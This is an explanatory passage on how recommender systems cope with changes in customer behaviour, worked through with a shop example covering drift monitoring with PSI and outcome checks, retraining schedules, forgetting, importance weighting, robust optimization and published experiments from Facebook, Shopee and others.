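In a live test, the two models are shown to different people, so the covariance between their estimated click rates is about zero. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, the difference between them has a standard error of 0.42. On recorded data, both models are tested on the same customers, so a lucky sample tends to raise both estimates. If each has a standard error of 0.5 points and their correlation is 0.9, the standard error of the difference is only 0.22. But using the same customers only reduces chance errors. If the recorded data is out of date, both estimates can be wrong in ways that a larger sample won't fix.

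The result of a live test also depends on who visits while it runs. According to *Enhancing External Validity of Experiments with Ongoing Sampling* (2025), short tests include too many heavy users. Suppose half of a shop's customers visit every week and half visit once every ten weeks. A one-week test would include all of the first group but only about a tenth of the second, so weekly visitors would make up about 91% of the sample.

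People may also respond to a change because it is new. For example, *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) notes that people may open notifications at first and later ignore them. The paper suggests measuring this effect by comparing people who are seeing the change for the first time with people who have already seen it many times.

Even a test without these problems measures only the period in which it runs. *Controlled Experimentation in Continuous Experimentation* (2021) gives the example of results from the Christmas shopping week, which may not apply to the weeks after it. In August, a live test with 10,000 visits for each option would bring about 840 clicks for the shop's model and 600 for showing everyone the lunchbox. The difference of 6.6 standard errors would give the shop good reason to deploy the model. In the harsher October, the same test would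 bring about 540 clicks for the model and 600 for the lunchbox. The model would now be the worse choice, but the difference would be only 1.8 standard errors, so the shop might attribute it to chance.

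## Detecting a shift and updating the model

In the harsher October, even a live test with 10,000 visits for each option might not show that the shop's model has become the worse choice. The shop can detect the problem much sooner by checking the students' clicks. Suppose it shows everyone the backpack for 1,000 October visits, 300 of them by students. The model predicts 30 clicks from the students, but they click only 12 times. The standard error is √(300 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 5.2, so the shortfall is about 3.5 standard errors, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

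A comparison like this is an outcome monitor, because it checks predictions against what customers did. An input monitor checks only whether the mix of customers, products or situations has changed.

### Monitoring inputs and outcomes

Lenders often monitor inputs with the population stability index (PSI):

PSI = the sum over all groups of (q − p) × ln(q / p)

Here p is a group's share of the training data and q is its share of recent data. Between August and October, the students' share of visits falls from 60% to 30% and the parents' share rises from 40% to 70%, so the PSI is (−0.3) × ln(0.5) + 0.3 × ln(1.75) = 0.21 + 0.17 = 0.38. By the usual rule of thumb, which *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) attributes to Lewis, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, and a PSI of 0.25 or more means a substantial one. The shop would get an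 alarm in both Octobers, although the model is still right about both groups in the milder one. If students lost interest in the backpack but the mix of visitors stayed the same, the PSI would be 0.

Lenders accept this weakness because they can't wait for outcomes. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) notes that they typically calculate the PSI on recent data, before they know how the borrowers have performed. A shop sees most clicks within minutes, so it can monitor outcomes too, but it has to choose the measure carefully. The table assumes that everyone sees the backpack and that there are enough visits to ignore chance variation.

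| | August | New mix only | New taste only | New mix and new taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 0 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Overall click rate | 8.0% | 6.5% | 4.4% | 4.7% |
| Average squared error | 0.073 | 0.060 | 0.044 | 0.046 |
| Normalized entropy | 0.985 | 0.983 | 1.083 | 1.039 |

The overall click rate falls in all three cases, so the shop can't use it to tell whether the model has gone wrong. The squared error is misleading here because it falls whenever clicks become rarer, and it falls most when the students' taste changes.

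Normalized entropy, which Facebook's engineers used in *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014), corrects for this. Log loss is the average of −ln(the probability the model gave to what happened). Normalized entropy is the model's log loss divided by the log loss of a model that predicts the overall click rate for everyone. A value above 1 means the shop would make better predictions by ignoring who the customer is. Normalized entropy barely changes in the milder October but rises above 1 in both cases where taste has changed.

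The shop could also compare total clicks with the model's prediction. For the 1,000 visits in the harsher October, the model predicts 65 clicks and the shop gets 47, a difference of 2.3 standard errors. That is weaker evidence than the 3.5 standard errors for students alone, because the parents' clicks add noise. Changes in different groups can also cancel out. If parents' click rate had risen from 5% to 7.6%, the total would have been about 65, matching the prediction.

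An input monitor can't distinguish a real change in the mix from an error in the shop's own software. Suppose a bug records half of August's students as parents. The log contains 30% students and 70% parents, exactly as in October, and the PSI is again 0.38. But the group labeled "parents" now includes many students, so its click rate for the backpack is 7.1% instead of 5%. An outcome monitor for each group would catch this. The shop should fix the bug before it retrains the model, or the next model will learn from wrong group labels.

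Outcome monitors have a gap of their own, since without random tests they cover only the products that the shop already recommends.

### When outcomes arrive late

Purchase data takes longer to arrive than click data. Suppose 5% of student visits eventually lead to a purchase, and 60% of those purchases happen within a day. One day after 1,000 student visits, the shop has recorded 30 purchases. If it compares them with the 50 that the model predicted, it will wrongly conclude that demand has fallen by 40%.

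The shop can avoid this by comparing October's purchases after one day with August's after one day. Even then, it could mistake a delay for a loss of interest. If students start to compare prices before buying, so that only 40% of purchases happen within a day, the one-day count falls from 30 to 20 while the final count stays at 50. Waiting two weeks would show whether purchases were lost or only delayed, but the shop would then detect every real change two weeks late.

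Late outcomes also affect retraining. If the shop labels yesterday's visits without a purchase as refusals, the retrained model will underestimate how much recent customers buy. The shop can leave the newest visits out of the training data, but those visits are the best evidence of what customers want now. Until the outcomes arrive, an input monitor gives some warning that conditions have changed.

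### Testing whether the data have changed

The same PSI can be strong or weak evidence of a change, depending on how much data the shop has. When nothing has changed and the training log is very large, the PSI still averages roughly:

(number of groups − 1) / (number of recent visits)

With 50 groups and 400 recent visits, the PSI would average more than 0.12 even if nothing had changed, and the rule of thumb already counts that as a small change. Near the upper threshold of 0.25, chance can also hide a change. *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022) reports a case where the average PSI over many simulated datasets was above 0.25, but 27.5% of the datasets had a PSI below 0.25.

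*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) derives standard errors for the PSI, so that a lender can test whether a given value could be due to chance. A statistically significant shift can still be too small to matter. Suppose the students' share falls from 60% to 58% over 100,000 visits. The drop is almost 13 standard errors, so it is clearly not due to chance, but the PSI is only 0.002 and the shop can probably ignore it.

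New products can make the PSI infinite. If the shop calculates the index over the products it shows, this happens on the first day it shows the tablet pen, because p is 0 for the pen. According to the same paper, a related measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. If the pen takes 2% of all displays and the other products keep their relative shares, the divergence is only 0.007.

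A real shop records too many features of its customers to divide them into a few groups. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared methods of testing for a shift in data with many dimensions. They took two well-known sets of small images and altered the test data, for example by adding noise or removing some images of one class. They then gave each method between 10 and 10,000 unlabeled images from the altered data and checked whether it detected the change.

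Most of the methods first reduce each image to fewer numbers and then compare the two sets of numbers with a standard statistical test. One such test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The best method overall used the outputs of a classifier already trained to label the images. A shop could similarly test whether the distribution of its model's predictions has changed.

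This can miss changes in the inputs that don't affect the predictions. The shop's model predicts a 6% click rate for the lunchbox for both students and parents, so its lunchbox predictions would stay the same however the mix of visitors changed. Missing that change seems harmless, since the shop mainly cares about changes that affect what it recommends. But the predictions also stay the same when only taste changes, because they depend on x and not on what customers do.

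Another method is to train a second model, called a domain classifier, to tell old data from new. If the classifier does better than chance on held-back data, the two sets differ. Given equal numbers of visits from August and October, its best rule is to guess August for students and October for parents. That rule would be right on 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 70% = 65% of visits. On 1,000 held-back visits, that is 9.5 standard errors above the 50% expected by chance.

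If only the students' taste had changed, the classifier would do no better than chance. Adding clicks to its inputs would raise its accuracy only to 51.8%, which is about 1 standard error above chance on 1,000 visits. The shop gets much stronger evidence by comparing students' clicks with the model's predictions, because that comparison covers only the group whose taste changed.

Rabanser and colleagues also suggest a way to check whether a shift is harmful. The developers label the new cases that the domain classifier identifies as new with the most confidence, then measure the original model's accuracy on them. This needs far fewer labels than checking every new case. In the harsher October, however, it would make the model look more accurate than it is. The most typical October visitors are parents, and the model is still right about them. All its errors are on students, who were more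 common in August.

### Too many alarms

A shop with many products and types of customer may want a separate monitor for each combination. If it had 1,000 monitors, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm per day, it would get about 50 false alarms a day when nothing had changed, and its staff would soon learn to ignore them.

A standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. Rabanser and colleagues use it when they test many dimensions separately, because it works however the tests are related. With 1,000 monitors, each may raise a false alarm only 0.005% of the time, so the threshold rises from about 2 standard errors to about 4.1.

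Real changes then take longer to find. With the students' click rate at 4% instead of 10%, the expected shortfall reaches 2 standard errors after about 100 student visits and 4.1 after about 410. The correction also covers only one day's checks, so the shop would still get at least one false alarm on about 18 days a year.

The shop could use its most sensitive monitors only for the products that bring in the most clicks, and check the rest less often with more data. It could also raise an alarm only when a shortfall is large as well as unlikely to be due to chance. A fall from 10% to 9.8% isn't worth an alarm even if the shop has enough visits to be sure of it, since students would still prefer the backpack to the lunchbox.

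### Finding the cause

Once the shop knows that results have changed, it can use the method of Cai and colleagues to estimate how much of the change comes from the mix of customers and how much from their responses. For the harsher October, the shop could attribute a fall of 2.64 points to taste by comparing click rates on a shared mix of 44% students and 56% parents. It could find that mix just by counting the visitors of each type. With thousands of features, the shop can't estimate how common each possible kind of customer is, so Cai and colleagues use a domain classifier instead.

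Each August visit gets a weight equal to the classifier's probability that it came from October, and each October visit gets the probability that it came from August. A classifier trained on equal numbers of visits from each month gives a student visit a probability of 0.3 / (0.6 + 0.3) = 0.33 of being from October, and a parent visit 0.7 / (0.4 + 0.7) = 0.64. August's students then have a total weight of 0.6 × 0.33 = 0.20 and its parents 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.25, so students again make up 44% of the total weight.

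The method needs some outcomes from the new period, but far fewer than training a new model would. With the 1,000 October visits, the 2.64-point estimate has a standard error of about 0.7, if we treat August's click rates and both mixes as known. The 95% interval is roughly 1.3 to 4.0 points. This is too wide to measure the effect precisely, but it excludes zero, which is enough to establish that taste has changed.

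A new product such as the tablet pen gets almost no weight in the shared mix, because the classifier can identify any visit with the pen as an October visit. Poor predictions for the pen therefore count as a change in the mix, in the method's third and last step, from the shared mix to October's. If most of the loss comes from that step, Cai and colleagues recommend collecting data on the new or rare cases and retraining on it. For the shop, this means showing the pen to more people rather than discarding August's data about backpacks, which wouldn't help.

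The result depends on how the shop measures performance. If it used squared error, the students' change in taste would appear as an improvement of 0.021, and a manager might conclude that the model didn't need an update.

### How much old data to keep

Suppose the shop updates its estimate of how often students click on the backpack. It has 100 clicks from 1,000 showings in August and, so far, 4 clicks from 100 showings in October. If it pools them, the estimate is 104 / 1,100 = 9.5%, and the shop keeps recommending the backpack, even though students now click on it less often than on the lunchbox, which they click on 6% of the time. If students kept clicking at their October rates, the pooled estimate would fall below 6% only after 2,000 October showings. By then, the shop would have lost about 40 clicks by not recommending the lunchbox instead.

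October's data alone give a click rate of 4%, which leads to the right choice. But the 95% interval runs from roughly 0% to 8%, so the shop can't be sure that students prefer the lunchbox. With only 100 showings, about one sample in ten would have a click rate above 6% by chance, which would lead the shop to keep the backpack.

The shop could instead count each August showing as a fraction of an October one. To get an estimate below 6%, the fraction would have to be less than 1/20. Whether such a heavy discount makes sense depends on how much the true click rate has changed and how precisely the shop knows the new one. If the final estimate is a weighted average of August's rate and October's, the weight on August that gives the lowest average squared error is:

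weight on August = V(October) / (V(October) + V(August) + d²)

V is the square of each month's standard error and d is the true change between the months, all in percentage points.

| True October rate | October showings | Best weight on August |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 100 | 9% |
| 9% | 100 | 81% |
| 9% | 10,000 | 4% |

After a small change, the old data are still the better guide until the shop has collected a lot of new data, but after a large change they are a poor guide almost immediately. The shop doesn't know the size of the change in advance, so it has to try discounting the old data at several rates and see which rate best predicts the following week. The rate that works best in calm weeks will discount the old data too little after a shock.

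### How often to retrain

Facebook's engineers found that training their ad-click model every day instead of every week lowered its normalized entropy by about 1%. They reported that fresher data helped slightly, but much less than adding a valuable feature or choosing the right model. Combining decision trees with logistic regression, for instance, improved on either method alone by more than 3%.

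Still, 1% may be worth more than it sounds. In August, knowing which visitors were students and which were parents lowered the shop's normalized entropy by only 1.5%, but it let the shop get clicks on 8.4% of visits instead of 8%.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict Koren's finding that giving old ratings less weight made predictions worse, because how often to retrain and how much old data to keep are separate decisions. A shop can retrain every day on its entire log. The amount of data also matters, as it did for Instacart. Facebook had more than 750 million daily users, so a single day could supply plenty of new evidence, as in the last row of the table. Koren's sparse ratings are closer to the middle row.

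The most useful features in Facebook's model summarized the past behavior of the user or the ad. Such features may make frequent retraining less important. If one of the shop's features is the backpack's click rate among students last week, that rate will fall in October, and a model that relies on it will lower its prediction without retraining.

This works only if the features are up to date. *SCaLRec* (Zheng and Yin, 2026) studies recommenders in which a large language model on a server summarizes a user's interests as an embedding. Running the language model for every request takes too much computation, so the user's device stores the embedding and combines it with the user's latest choices. On Foursquare data about visits to places, the rankings got steadily worse as the stored embedding aged, even though the rest of the system had the latest choices. Updating the embedding could help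 even without retraining the model.

In other cases, a model that nobody retrains can become useless within a year. Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat (2026), in *From Competition to Collaboration*, trained a classifier on three months of questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, to predict which questions would get many views. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen popular question higher than a randomly chosen unpopular one, fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45 in 52 weeks. Guessing would give 0.5, so by the end the classifier scored the unpopular question higher more than half the time, because some of the patterns it had learned had reversed.

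New topics may explain some of this. The questions came mostly from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, and the paper's examples of popular questions from May 2025 include several about new AI tools. One is about MCP, a standard for connecting AI models to other software. MCP came out four months after the classifier's training data ended.

When Fono and colleagues retrained the classifier every 13 weeks on all the data up to that point, its AUC mostly stayed between 0.65 and 0.70. It rose to about 0.80 in the retraining weeks and then fell back. The forum may have changed so quickly that much of the benefit disappeared within weeks, or some of the test questions in the retraining weeks may also have been in the training data. Each retraining gave the classifier more data as well as newer data, so the newer data may not explain the whole improvement.

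A shop can use its own rate of decline to choose a schedule. Suppose the model loses 2 more clicks per day with each day since its last update, and an update costs as much as 100 clicks are worth. If the shop updates every T days, its average daily cost in clicks is:

(2 × T) / 2 + 100 / T

The first term is the average loss from an outdated model and the second is the cost of updating. The total is lowest, at 20 clicks a day, when T = 10 days. It would be 21 with weekly updates, 33 with monthly updates and 101 with daily updates, so the exact interval matters little as long as it is roughly right. If the model got worse four times as fast, the best interval would be half as long.

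### Updating without forgetting

Full retraining starts from random numbers and learns from the whole log. It is simple but takes a lot of compute when the log is large. Fine-tuning starts from the current model's numbers and trains only on new rows. Industrial recommenders like the one Zhang and colleagues describe at Kuaishou fine-tune the latest model on each new time window.

A company can't make a model larger by fine-tuning alone, because the new parts have no trained parameters to start from. Zhang and colleagues expanded a model from 0.31 billion to 1 billion parameters by copying parts of the old one and setting the new parts so that their effects initially canceled out. The larger model therefore started with the same predictions as the smaller one. Reusing trained models through this method and a related one took 72% less GPU time than training the new models from scratch.

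The other drawback is that training on new data can make the model less accurate on everything else, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Suppose students' click rate for the lunchbox rises from 6% to 9%, while their rate for the backpack stays at 10%. All the new rows are about the lunchbox. The student embedding is (2, 1), the backpack's is (5, 0) and the lunchbox's is (2, 2). For simplicity, the shop updates only the student embedding.

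| Update | Student embedding | Score for the lunchbox | Score for the backpack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 6 | 10 |
| Fine-tuning on lunchbox rows | (2.75, 1.75) | 9 | 13.75 |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty that halves the change | (2.375, 1.375) | 7.5 | 11.875 |
| Fine-tuning with some old backpack rows | (2, 2.5) | 9 | 10 |

Fine-tuning corrects the lunchbox's score but makes the backpack's score wrong, although nothing about the backpack has changed. A penalty on moving away from the old embedding, a simple form of knowledge distillation, reduces the backpack's error but leaves the lunchbox's score too low. Experience replay, which adds old rows to the new ones, gets both scores right here because the old backpack rows are still accurate. If students had also lost interest in backpacks, training on those rows would make the backpack's score too high.

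Stability is a model's ability to keep what it has learned, and plasticity is its ability to learn new patterns. Most earlier methods for updating recommenders tried to increase stability. *Embracing Plasticity* (Yoo, Kang and colleagues, 2025) argues that recommenders need more plasticity for some customers than ordinary fine-tuning provides.

An initial experiment compared fine-tuning with full retraining on Amazon reviews. Retraining did better when the reviews were shuffled so that their order had no meaning, but fine-tuning did better when they were kept in order. For video games, the share of customers' choices that appeared in the top ten recommendations was 1.38% with fine-tuning and 0.88% with retraining.

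This doesn't mean the old data were harmful, because fine-tuning started from a model trained on them. The recommender in these tests also didn't use dates, so retraining gave a 2018 review the same influence as one from the latest period. Koren's best model avoided this by using the date of every rating.

Fine-tuning had a bigger advantage over retraining for "dynamic" customers, whose preferences had changed more, than for "stable" ones. On video games, the gain was 0.44 points for dynamic customers and 0.26 for stable ones. But Yoo and colleagues identified dynamic customers by how much fine-tuning had changed their embeddings. Customers with more informative new data would tend to be classified as dynamic, so the result doesn't show that changing tastes caused the difference.

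The PISA method groups the products into clusters and measures how much each customer's match with those clusters changes during an update. It pulls the embeddings of the most stable customers toward their embeddings in the previous model. For the most dynamic customers, it fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on the new data, then pulls their embeddings toward the ones in that copy. Customers in between can get ordinary fine-tuning.

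PISA, or a version of it that only increases plasticity, beat the best competing method by an average of 6.79% across three datasets. But the scores were low. On CDs and vinyl, PISA's top ten included 1.03% of the customers' choices, compared with 0.95% for the best competitor. PISA's score had a standard deviation of 0.09 points between runs.

### Measuring stability and plasticity

Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre (2026), in *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems*, propose a way to measure both properties directly. They train one model on an earlier period and another on the earlier and later periods together, then test both models on held-back choices from each period:

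stability = 1 − (old model's score on the earlier period − new model's score on the earlier period)

plasticity = new model's score on the later period − old model's score on the later period

The experiment used 5-star book reviews by 1,488 people on Goodreads, with 2013 as the earlier period and 2014 as the later one. To ensure there was a shift to adapt to, the researchers gave half of the 2014 books new IDs, so that the models would treat them as new. Each model's score was the share of people whose held-back book was in its top 20 recommendations.

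| Recommender | Stability | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbors (similar users' choices) | 1.038 | 0.180 |
| Matrix factorization (embeddings) | 0.989 | 0.283 |
| NeuMF (a neural network) | 1.008 | 0.276 |

Retraining made the nearest-neighbor method 3.8 points better on the 2013 choices, while matrix factorization got 1.1 points worse. Matrix factorization gained the most on the 2014 choices. Lavoura and colleagues suggest that nearest-neighbor methods are more stable because they essentially memorize who chose what, so new data don't replace the old. An embedding has a fixed number of values, and changing them to fit new choices can make them fit old ones less well.

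The difference in plasticity is much larger than the difference in stability. With 1,488 held-back choices, a single score can have a standard error of up to 1.3 points, so the 1.1-point loss could be chance. The new models were also trained on the same people's choices from 2014, which may have helped them predict choices from 2013. Lavoura and colleagues acknowledge this leakage and are working on a version of the test without it.

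Their plasticity scores may also reflect new products more than new tastes. The old model couldn't recommend any of the books with new IDs, so much of the new model's advantage probably came from having training data on them. To measure how quickly each recommender adapts to a change in taste, the researchers could keep the IDs the same and change which books people choose.

A shop can use different kinds of update at different times. According to RecSys' *Accepted Contributions* (2026), Russo, La Gatta and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an agent that decides when to update a recommender and whether to retrain it fully, fine-tune it or use a sample of the data. The agent can make only a limited number of updates. On movie ratings and Yelp reviews, it did better than fixed schedules for three types of recommender, and the best timing depended on the type.

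An agent like this learns from how quickly models got worse in the past, so it might respond badly to a change unlike any in its training data. In spring 2020, for example, an agent trained on ordinary months might have saved its updates for later while customers were already buying different things. A monitor on recent clicks could trigger an extra update if the shop had enough budget left.

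## Training a recommender to withstand shifts

However often the shop updates its model, each update comes after the change it responds to. Suppose a one-day sale raises parents' click rate for the backpack from 5% to 12%. The model still shows parents the lunchbox, which they click on 6% of the time, so the shop loses 6 clicks per 100 parent visits that day. The shop's random test records the higher rate, and the shop retrains the model overnight on the day's data. The new model shows parents the backpack, but the sale has ended and their click rate is 5% again. The shop now loses 1 click per 100 parent visits because of the update.

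A robust model would perform acceptably over a stated range of shifts without the shop having to wait for new data. Methods for training one differ in what they assume will change and in how much the shop must know about deployment beforehand. Tamang and colleagues use "domain adaptation" for methods that require unlabeled deployment data, such as October visits without the clicks, and "domain generalization" for methods that require no deployment data.

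### Weighting for a new mix of customers

If the shop knows what mix of visitors to expect, it can weight August's data to match. Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each row by how common its x is in deployment relative to training:

weighted loss = (1/n) × the sum of w(x) × L(y, f(x)), where w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

Suppose p(x) is the frequency of x in the training data and q(x) is its frequency in deployment. Weighting each example of x by q(x) / p(x) gives those examples a total weight of p(x) × q(x) / p(x) = q(x), their share in deployment. Inverse-propensity weighting uses the same arithmetic to correct for which products customers saw.

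For October, students get a weight of 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5 and parents get 0.7 / 0.4 = 1.75. The backpack's weighted click rate in August is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 10% + 0.4 × 1.75 × 5% = 6.5%, which is its actual rate in the milder October. The shop can calculate these weights before it has any October clicks. It can also get them from a domain classifier, which gives a student visit a 1/3 probability of being from October and a 2/3 probability of being from August. The ratio of these probabilities is 0.5, the same as the student weight.

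The method assumes covariate shift, so it can't predict a change in taste. In the harsher October, the weighted estimate is still 6.5%, but the true rate is 4.7%. The tablet pen is also a problem because its frequency in August was zero, which would make its weight infinite.

Uneven weights also make the data less useful. A common estimate of the useful number of rows is the total number of rows divided by the average squared weight. For the shop, that average is 0.6 × 0.5² + 0.4 × 1.75² = 1.375, so 10,000 August rows are about as useful as 7,300 rows from October's mix. If parents had made only 1% of August's visits, each of their rows would have a weight of 70, and the same 10,000 rows would be about as useful as 200.

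As with inverse-propensity weighting, none of this changes the recommendations of a model that has separate rates for students and parents.

### Preparing for the worst mix

Suppose the shop has a page for visitors who haven't logged in. It can't tell students from parents there, so it shows everyone the same product. It also doesn't know what October's mix will be, only the range in which the students' share is likely to fall. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) chooses the model that does best under the worst distribution in a set U:

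minimize over f the maximum over Q in U of the average of L(y, f(x)) under Q

The shop can count each visit without a click as a loss of 1. If a share s of visits come from students, the backpack's click rate is 5% + s × 5%, and the lunchbox's is always 6%. The backpack has the lower expected loss when students make up more than 20% of visits.

| Students' share in U | Backpack's worst click rate | Lunchbox's worst click rate | Choice | Click rate in August |
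|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% to 90% | 6.5% | 6% | Backpack | 8% |
| 10% to 90% | 5.5% | 6% | Lunchbox | 6% |

The shop gives up 2 points in August by widening the range, and gains half a point if the students' share falls to 10%. If the share were always either 60% or 10%, the lunchbox would get more clicks on average only when the lower share occurred more than 80% of the time. DRO doesn't use such probabilities, only whether a mix belongs to U, so one unlikely mix can determine the recommendation.

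A less cautious rule would minimize the largest regret, meaning the gap between the chosen product and the one that would have been best. With the wider range, the shop would then keep the backpack, because it is never more than 0.5 points behind the lunchbox, while the lunchbox can be 3.5 points behind the backpack.

Unlike importance weighting, DRO can be used to prepare for changes in taste. If the shop allows for students' click rate to fall to 4%, the backpack's worst rate in the narrower range becomes 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 5% = 4.1%, and the shop chooses the lunchbox. That would be right for the harsher October, but it would lower the click rate in August by 2 points. The shop also can't tell from August's log whether to prepare for a fall to 8%, 4% or 1%. If it allowed for every click rate to fall to zero, both products would have the same worst case, and it couldn't use DRO to choose between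 them.

The choice of loss can also have odd effects. In one version, called group DRO, training minimizes the loss of whichever group in the training data has the highest loss. Suppose the shop uses squared error and needs a single predicted click rate for the backpack. The students' loss is at least 0.09 because their clicks vary so much by chance, while the parents' loss is no more than 0.05 for any prediction between 5% and 10%. Group DRO therefore reduces only the students' loss and predicts 10% for everyone, which is twice the parents' true rate. Ordinary training would predict 8%.

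Zhao and colleagues tested DRO in recommenders built on language models. They compared ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO) with Dr.DPO, a version that uses DRO to cope with errors in the preference data. Dr.DPO put the right item in the top ten more often than DPO on book ratings (0.39% of the time, compared with 0.19%) but less often on movie ratings (0.17%, compared with 0.43%).

### Looking for relations that last

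Invariant learning assumes that some relations between features and responses persist while others change. The shop divides its log into environments, such as months or regions, and looks for a model that works in all of them. One method, V-REx, adds a penalty for uneven performance:

average loss + λ × variance of the loss across environments

Suppose the shop didn't record which visitors were students. In July most app users are students, so app use predicts clicks on the backpack. In August the shop advertises the app to parents, and app users become less likely than other visitors to click on the backpack. App use is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts well in some data but may not in other data. A model that relied on it would have a low loss in July and a high loss in August. The penalty would push the model toward a steadier feature, such as whether the visitor had searched for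 textbooks.

Another method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), looks for features from which one and the same predictor is the best possible in every environment.

The result depends on how the shop divides its log. *ELBO_TDS* (Zhu, Fu et al., 2025) points out that it's unclear how long a period should count as one environment. Students' interest in backpacks looks permanent if the shop compares the two halves of August, but unreliable if it compares August with the harsher October.

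A relation that changes can still be useful to a recommender. A model that learned to ignore students' unreliable interest in backpacks would show them the lunchbox next August, even though the backpack would again get 4 more clicks per 100 student visits. Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026) make this objection to invariant learning in *Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation*. They try to keep the changing preferences and model them separately.

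Finally, a model can have equal losses without being good. The shop's model is right in both August and the milder October, but its squared error is lower in October, and V-REx would penalize the difference. A model that predicts a 50% click rate for everyone would get no penalty, because its squared error is 0.25 on every visit. The shop would have to keep λ small enough that accuracy counts for more than equal losses.

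### Training on simulated fluctuations

Shopee, an online shopping company, trains its search recommender on simulated day-to-day changes. Zhu and colleagues first measured the real changes in three kinds of features: statistics, such as an item's recent click rate; sequences of a customer's past actions; and categories, such as the type of product. All of them fluctuated, but the changes didn't add up to much over time. The researchers therefore assumed that, over a short enough period, preferences have a stable core with temporary fluctuations around it.

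Part of this evidence is weaker than it sounds. Zhu and colleagues call click rates stable because, for most items, the three-day average had a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) below 4. But a click rate must be between 0% and 100%, so an item with a mean of 5% can't have a coefficient above about 4.4. For such an item, a limit of 4 excludes almost nothing, though many items may be well below it.

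During training, the method makes several altered copies of each row. It divides the range of each statistic into equal bins and randomly moves the value up or down by a limited number of bins. If the backpack's click rate last week was 8%, one copy might have 7% and another 10%. The method also hides some of the customer's past actions and sets some category embeddings to zero. Each copy changes only a random subset of the features, so it stays realistic.

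A neural network turns the features of the customer and the product into embeddings, and training minimizes:

prediction loss + α × (reconstruction loss + consistency loss)

The prediction loss is the ordinary loss on the unaltered rows. The consistency loss is the average squared distance between the copies' embeddings and their mean. For example, if an embedding were a single number and three copies had embeddings of 1.7, 2.0 and 2.3, the loss would be (0.09 + 0 + 0.09) / 3 = 0.06.

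The model could reduce the consistency loss to zero by giving every customer the same embedding, but then it couldn't tell them apart. The reconstruction loss prevents this. It measures how accurately a second network can recover the original features from the embedding. Zhu and colleagues give the example of customers who all like iPhones, some of whom don't mind paying more for the newest model. A method that only grouped similar customers might lose that difference.

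This training assumes that future changes will resemble the simulated ones. Each altered copy represents a customer whose lasting tastes are the same, so the consistency loss trains the model to discount small changes in the backpack's recent click rate. That is useful if the rate fell from 8% to 7% by chance. In the harsher October the fall is real, and a model that discounts it will be slower to stop recommending the backpack. The prediction loss counteracts this tendency, because it is lower when the model makes good use of the recent rate. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't try to simulate every kind of shift.

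They tested the method on 13 days of Shopee's data, using the last day as the test. The AUC rose from about 0.798 with ordinary training to 0.804 for clicks, and from 0.892 to 0.893 for purchases. Altering the statistics helped most and altering the categories helped least. On a larger dataset with 28 billion training rows, the AUC was on average 0.93% higher for clicks and 0.69% higher for purchases. A competing method that also learned from altered copies raised it by 0.51% and 0.34%, so about half of the improvement may not depend on this objective.

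The strongest evidence is a two-week live test in which Shopee ran its usual system with and without the method. Sales value per user was 2.33% higher with the method, and human raters scored the relevance of the results 0.2% higher. Zhu and colleagues don't give a margin of error for the sales figure, which matters because spending varies so much between users. Suppose the standard deviation of spending per user is ten times the mean. With a million users in each group, the difference would have a standard error of 1.4%, so a gain of 2.33% could be due to chance. With ten million, the standard error would be 0.45%, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

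A major promotion took place during the test. When it started, the usual system became much worse at predicting the next hour's behavior, while the system with the new method stayed more stable and recovered faster. Both kept training on new data throughout, so the method helped in the period before updates could catch up. This was only one promotion at one company, but it is similar to the one-day sale problem.

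### Comparisons with ordinary training

Research outside recommendation gives reasons for caution about robust training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets that each cover several domains, such as photographs and sketches. The researchers trained models on all but one of a dataset's domains and tested them on the remaining one. When they tuned every method in the same way, none beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average.

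*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) ran similar comparisons on data that change over time, including news headlines and hospital records. Performance averaged 20% lower on later data than on data from the training period. Invariant learning and the other methods tested didn't consistently do better than ordinary training.

Neither benchmark included recommenders, but Zhu and colleagues have since found similar results for invariant learning in recommendation. They tested IRM, V-REx and a related method called RVP. On KuaiRand-1K, a public dataset from 1,000 users of Kuaishou's video app, the AUC for predicting likes was 0.9053 with ordinary training and between 0.9043 and 0.9049 with these methods. The differences are smaller than the variation between training runs.

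On Shopee's data, the three methods did clearly worse than ordinary training. Their AUC was about 0.78 for clicks, compared with 0.80 for ordinary training, and about 0.84 for purchases, compared with 0.89. Their results also got worse as the models kept training each day. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the methods overfitted when they went back over old periods, and that lasting relations are hard to find. Since the researchers were promoting their own method, they may have had less reason to get the best out of these three, though they did search for good settings for all of them.

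Training with simulated fluctuations did better on KuaiRand-1K, with an AUC of 0.9112. Just adding the altered copies to the training data gave 0.9032, no better than ordinary training, so the improvement didn't come from the extra rows alone.

Even so, none of these models had learned much about which videos a particular user would like. When Zhu and colleagues compared only items shown to the same user, ordinary training scored 0.509 and their method scored 0.519, while guessing would score 0.5. The high overall AUC probably comes from identifying which users like a lot of videos. Like the customer biases in Koren's model, this improves the predictions but doesn't help choose a video for anyone.

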